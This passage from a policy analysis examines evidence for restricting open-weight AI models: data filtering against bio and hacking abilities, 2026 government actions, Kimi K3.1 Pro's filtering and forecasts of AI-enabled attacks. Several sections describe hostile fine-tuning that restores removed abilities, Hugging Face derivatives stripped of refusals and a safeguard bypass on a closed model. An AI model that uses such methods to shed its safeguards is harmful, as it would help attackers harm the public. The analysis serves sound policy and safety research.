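O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained fairly small language models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on the same collection without the documents that an automatic filter had linked to dangerous biology. The filtered models did much worse on the removed subjects but as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then imitated an attacker by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models' resistance to this training is the basis for the British institute's finding that filtering works far better than defences added afterwards.

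An attack with an unfiltered open-weight model would therefore count mainly against developers who had skipped filtering. Filtering also takes useful knowledge away from vaccine researchers, but approved researchers could get it from a closed service instead.

Filtering has limits beyond a user's ability to supply the missing documents. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with about 7 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models have more than a hundred times as many. A model that reasons well may also need less stored knowledge. Anthropic reports from its own research that training one model on another's output can pass on dangerous abilities in biology even when the output hardly mentions the subject. The company made this claim while complaining about Chinese rivals and has not published the details, so it needs confirmation. If the claim is right, filtering will protect less as open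 models improve.

Biological design models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of the ordinary text used to train chatbots. Scientists use them to predict how a change will affect an organism or to propose new sequences. Many have open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

Specialised biological design models mostly help people who already have training and a laboratory, so trials with novices reveal almost nothing about their risks. These models may matter more for the worst outcomes than for the most likely ones. In Righetti's estimate, expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year if the imagined AI system can also help discover dangerous new viruses. His estimate concerns future systems, and he does not assume that this help would come from a specialised design model.

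Some developers of design models also filter their training data. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences released in 2025. Other researchers have since reported that fine-tuning can restore some of the missing ability. Filtering may therefore be less durable in a design model than it was in the language models of *Deep Ignorance*, possibly because a collection of sequences is small and directly replaces what the developer removed.

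An attack that depended on a design model would be a reason to restrict models trained on similar data, and perhaps the data itself, but a poor reason to withhold Llama or Qwen, which have different uses and users. This distinction is becoming less clear because a language model can now operate specialised tools for someone who doesn't know how to use them. In one of Anthropic's toxin cases, a researcher used Claude to build a system that generated and improved new molecules. If such a system ever led to a weapon, investigators would have to work out how much the language model and the design tools had each contributed. The two might come from different developers, one with open weights and one without.

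## Rules set in advance for when evidence should change release policy

Developers and governments have to decide about open weights before there is a biological attack to examine. There are already plenty of cases of hacking and abuse imagery, but people who agree on the facts still disagree about what to do about them. Both problems would be easier if the people involved had said beforehand what evidence would change their minds.

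### Why it matters when the test is written

Active Site announced the main measure of its laboratory trial in advance, so when that measure showed no benefit from AI, nobody could quietly substitute a more striking result. People who argue about open weights have made few such commitments. After an incident, a critic can choose the baseline that makes the model look decisive, and a defender can raise the threshold for what counts as serious.

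Choosing which kind of misuse counts after seeing what happens weakens the evidence. Suppose there are ten kinds of misuse, and each has a 10% chance of producing a shocking incident in a given year if open weights add no danger, or a 40% chance if they do. If someone named one kind in advance and then saw it happen, the evidence would favour danger by 4 to 1. Someone who waited for a shocking incident of any kind would see at least one in 65% of years if open weights added no danger and in 99% of years if they did, so the evidence would favour danger by only about 1.5 to 1.

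Defenders of open release may have the most to gain from setting the test early. An article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack would make "unpredictable, heavy-handed regulations" more likely, including export controls and limits on distributing models. A government with an agreed rule could consult it before reacting. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly, so governments currently have no such rule to consult.

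A rule written in advance can list only the dangers its writers have thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. It recommends systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios so that analysts can assign probabilities to a wider range of events. The list will still be incomplete, so a sensible rule would allow for unlisted harms but require stronger evidence before anyone acted on them.

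### NTIA's process without numbers

In July 2024 NTIA, the telecommunications agency that suggested watching closed models for early warnings, proposed a process for deciding when evidence should change release policy. It found too little evidence to restrict open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended collecting evidence on the risks and benefits of open and closed models, comparing that evidence with thresholds for particular risks, and acting if the evidence crossed them, for example by restricting access to some models.

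NTIA's report left the thresholds for later. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had commissioned the report. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, gave NTIA a different job, helping smaller businesses adopt open models.

Other parts of the American government now do some of what NTIA proposed. CAISI collects evidence by testing models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to choose a level of hacking ability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*. The benchmarking is classified, and the review before release is voluntary. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass the test, but outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold or whether officials changed the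 threshold afterwards.

### What "uniquely enable" leaves out

Meta's safety framework of February 2025 connected its thresholds to actions. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, unless it could reduce the risk. If a model gave significant uplift towards such a scenario without enabling it, Meta would hold back the release until it had made the model safer.

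"Uniquely" is a very demanding standard, requiring a probability of necessity close to 100% against every alternative, including rival open models. The DeepSeek models in the ARTEX attacks could not have met it, because the attackers had other capable models available. The rule also doesn't cover harms that are not catastrophic in any single case, such as abuse imagery, however many victims there are.

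Taken literally, the two definitions also leave a gap. A model that could guide someone through an entire attack, but no better than a competitor's model could, would fall outside the higher category and provide too much help to fit the lower one. Meta would presumably have treated such a model as dangerous anyway, but a written rule should let outsiders know that without having to guess.

Meta has since updated the policy. When it launched the closed model Muse Spark in April 2026, it said it had followed a newer document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. A company can have good reasons to revise its policy, but a threshold it can rewrite gives outsiders less assurance than a law or a contract would. The company could partly remedy this by keeping the old text public and reporting how each new model scores under both versions.

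### Scoring predictions about the first major attack

A prediction can partly serve as a threshold, because it commits somebody to a view before the event. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, Harvard's Belfer Center, October 15, 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack that uses AI for hacking or for biological or chemical weapons. It defines an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Some AI laws use similar figures.

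Stephen Casper discussed the work in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), and two of his forecasts there concern open weights. He said a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. He also said open models, which he puts about six months behind closed ones, might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

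The forecast about the attack is wrong if the attackers used a well-protected closed model. But after an attack, any closed model that helped will look poorly protected. To avoid judging protections in hindsight, somebody would have to rate the main services now, using the protections Casper lists, such as training against trick prompts, monitors on requests and answers, and checks on suspicious users. The forecast would also be correct if the model was either open or closed and poorly protected, so its success alone would not be evidence against open release. To test the case against open release, the forecast would need a separate probability for each of these two types of model.

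Scorers should also keep the forecast open when nobody can identify the model. Counting such a case as a failure would be unfair, because a private copy may leave no trace. The first *known* attack might involve a closed model even if an earlier one involved an open model that nobody detected.

"AI-enabled" also needs a definition. Casper mentions an attack in India in which, he says, people consulted models about making poisons such as ricin. Asking a chatbot for advice is a much weaker connection than depending on it. A scorer could require a probability of necessity (the chance that the harm would not have happened without the model) above 50%, the standard that American courts use, and name the baseline for comparison in advance.

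The Christmas forecast is much easier to score, because one laboratory can give both models the same test. The scorer still has to choose the test, the pass mark and the version of Mythos. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one of Anthropic's tests, but Casper appears to mean the newer Mythos 5. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The forecast could also fail if developers trained a strong enough model but kept its weights private.

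If open models reach that level, the absence of a disaster should also count as evidence. Casper sees credible risks within months or "a year or two", so critics of open weights could agree now to lower their estimate of the danger if no major cyberattack occurs within two years of the first open model passing the test. How much they lower it should depend on how reliably investigators can trace the models behind attacks.

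The choice of threshold can decide whether an event counts at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a threshold of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from an AI-driven event before the end of 2050. That sum is a hundred times the Belfer figure. NotPetya, a malware attack in 2017, did roughly $10 billion in damage. A similar attack today, using AI, would exceed the Belfer damage threshold but not the Institute's. The Belfer team might still not count it, because their subject is terrorism and Western governments blamed NotPetya on the Russian military.

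The median expert in that survey put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, at 70%. If the risk were constant, that would be about 4% to 5% a year. Most of these forecasters therefore already expect such an event eventually, so its occurrence alone shouldn't change their views much. The details would be more informative, especially whether the attackers used a private copy and whether they had an alternative.

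### What governments did in 2026

The American government took its most drastic step of the year against closed models. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring a licence for any foreign person to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. No victim had come forward, and the apparent trigger, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, was a way of getting around the safeguards.

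Two months later, the White House took a far lighter approach to open models. Officials told companies at a closed meeting on August 4 that open-weight models from Chinese developers would not be part of the voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that week that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

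This exemption matters less than it may seem to. A Chinese company would probably not have volunteered its unreleased models to the American government. CAISI can also test any open model once it is available, as it did with GLM-5.3 in September, though by then the result comes too late to affect the release. With the June letter and the August exemption, officials acted within days on a suspected weakness in models that Anthropic could correct, but asked for no tests of open models. One would expect them to be stricter about open models, because nobody can recall those after release.

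The order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies had a different purpose. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it on June 26, and the notice appeared months later. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, he did so mainly because DeepSeek's service collects personal information and stores data in China, where the government has wide powers to demand it. Agencies can request an exception, for example if they need DeepSeek to carry out a critical function.

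These are reasonable concerns about a hosted service, but they have little bearing on open release, because a copy on an agency's own server doesn't need to send prompts to China. The order also came before the ARTEX attacks and does nothing to prevent similar ones, since it covers federal procurement, which hackers don't use to get their software. It should not be cited as a case of a government changing its policy on open weights because of a proven harm.

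Officials have considered more direct measures. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the White House in July preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes proposals to put Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, on a trade blacklist and to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Evidence about a particular model can justify banning that model more easily than banning all Chinese models, but the administration has not published what evidence would lead it to ban a model or lift a ban.

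China was moving towards controls at the same time. In July its commerce ministry was reportedly talking with several large developers about limits on sending model weights abroad, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. In October the ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on AI tools that search for software flaws. Models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on use overseas, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg.

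The Chinese draft is closer to a rule set in advance than anything in Washington, because it is public and depends on what a technology can do, without requiring that anyone has been harmed. But what counts as "world-leading" changes as the technology advances, and the motive may be as much strategic as protective. Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. The draft's effect on open release will depend largely on whether officials treat publishing weights as an export.

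### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of a milder model

Chinese developers have already begun to limit what they release. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. Moonshot, which gave the most detailed account, removed hacking-related material from both the text and the practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. It introduced the model in late October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by November 4.

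The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. Constantin's (2026) *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33%.

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. If success on the test matched success in an attack, the formula for the probability of necessity would attribute 59% of K3.1 Pro's successes to the upgrade, compared with 64% without the filtering. By that measure, the filtering made K3.1 Pro slightly less dangerous, but it was still much more dangerous than Kimi K3.

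Attackers can also try to restore what Moonshot removed. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) summarises a talk in which Casper said that the protective techniques of the time, including filtering, withstood at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which are most of what it would need to relearn hacking. A useful outside test would therefore measure K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before and after an attempt to retrain it. As a starting point, TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in tests by the British and American agencies, Kimi K3 gained the ability to run code of its choice in none of 41 tasks on Chrome's V8 engine, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average.

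Moonshot also stated that it aims not to publish future weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute" includes closed models, this rule will rarely prevent a release, because open models usually trail the closed frontier by months. It would permit the release of a model as capable as one that Anthropic offers only to selected defenders, which would give criminals that ability for the first time. The rule has the same weakness as Meta's, since it compares a release with the best model in existence instead of the best one an attacker could get. A rule that compared releases with the best *open* model would be much stricter, and would have required Moonshot to publish how K3.1 Pro compared with GLM-5.3.

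Moonshot's announcement came about a week after the Chinese draft, but the company must have started filtering earlier, because a week is too short to retrain a model of this size. It may have acted out of caution or because it knew what the ministry was planning. Either way, it treated a test result as enough reason to change a release, without waiting for someone to be harmed.

### What still works after the weights have spread

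GLM-5.3 launched about four months after Mythos Preview was announced, and its weights followed two weeks later. If defenders repair half of the remaining known flaws every two months, about 84% would remain after two weeks and 25% after four months. A delay is much more useful if it lasts long enough for people to install repairs, and if outsiders can use the time. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights appeared.

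Delay and filtering can affect only models that developers have not yet released. The other remedies differ in how much they can do afterwards.

| Remedy | Before release | After copies have spread |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the weights | Gives defenders time for repairs | No effect on that model |
| Filtering the training data | Lowers dangerous ability and makes it harder to restore | No effect on that model |
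| Removal by hosting platforms | No role yet | Slows casual users, but downloaded copies keep working |
| Export controls on weights | Can delay or prevent publication | Very little effect |
| Duties on companies that run models for customers | Companies can prepare checks | Can stop customers, but not users of private copies |
| Repairing flaws and replacing old passwords | Helps against every model | Still helps against every model |

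Hosting platforms can remove models but do so unevenly. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) summarises an investigation of Hugging Face that the magazine Transformer published in November 2026. Hugging Face's rules forbid models for making malicious code. In early October the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose developer had advertised it for "offensive cyber operations". Other models by the same developer stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 version that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another GLM-5.3 derivative came with a claim that it had passed tests in writing ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes.

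Enforcing these rules consistently would inconvenience people who search for a ready-made model, probably the majority, but would do less to hinder those who planned ahead. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* reports that bloggers are urging people to save copies of GLM-5.3 and other models because they fear that Hugging Face will change or close after its sale to the chip company Nvidia. Security researchers also use models without refusals for legitimate work, so removing all such models from a platform would hurt some defenders.

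The number of models without refusals is a poor substitute for evidence of harm. Transformer found more than 6,500 on Hugging Face in July, Casper mentions 15,000, and the British organisation Tech Against Terrorism counted over 29,000 repositories. They may have searched in different ways, so the figures do not show a fourfold rise. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a version of Llama 3.1 without refusals scored about 3 out of 100 on Tech Against Terrorism's safety test, compared with 97 for the original. However, apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

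Tech Against Terrorism's researchers want developers to test, before releasing a model, whether users can remove its refusals. This is a sensible way to gather information, but requiring models to pass the test would currently amount to a ban on open release, because the researchers think people can probably remove refusals from every open-weight model.

Export controls on weights have the worst record. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered some closed models but excluded published weights, and the Trump administration is not enforcing it. An article in Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when open weights and the developers who adapt them are spread around the world. The June letter to Anthropic worked within hours because one company controlled all access, so a similar letter could not have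 worked for Kimi K3 after its release.

Controls on hardware and hosting are more likely to work, at least for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1,500 gigabytes, roughly 47 times the memory of a top consumer graphics card. Most criminals who want to use it at a practical speed will have to rent servers or pay a hosting company, and the supplier could close their accounts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop, so the same controls would hardly affect it, and the main protection is that it is less capable.

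Better reporting can also start after a release. In a CBS News interview on December 6 (*Transcript*, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for regulating how people use AI and for requiring the companies responsible and the victims to disclose cyberattacks by AI agents. Delangue has a commercial interest in keeping regulation away from the models, but disclosure would help whichever side is right. If investigators can trace only one attack in twenty to a model, a rule that requires three traced cases will take effect after about 60 attacks. Requiring victims to report promptly and preserve the attackers' files would raise that share. Victims would still often be unable to name the model, so a rule for open weights would have to count test results and controlled trials as well as actual victims.
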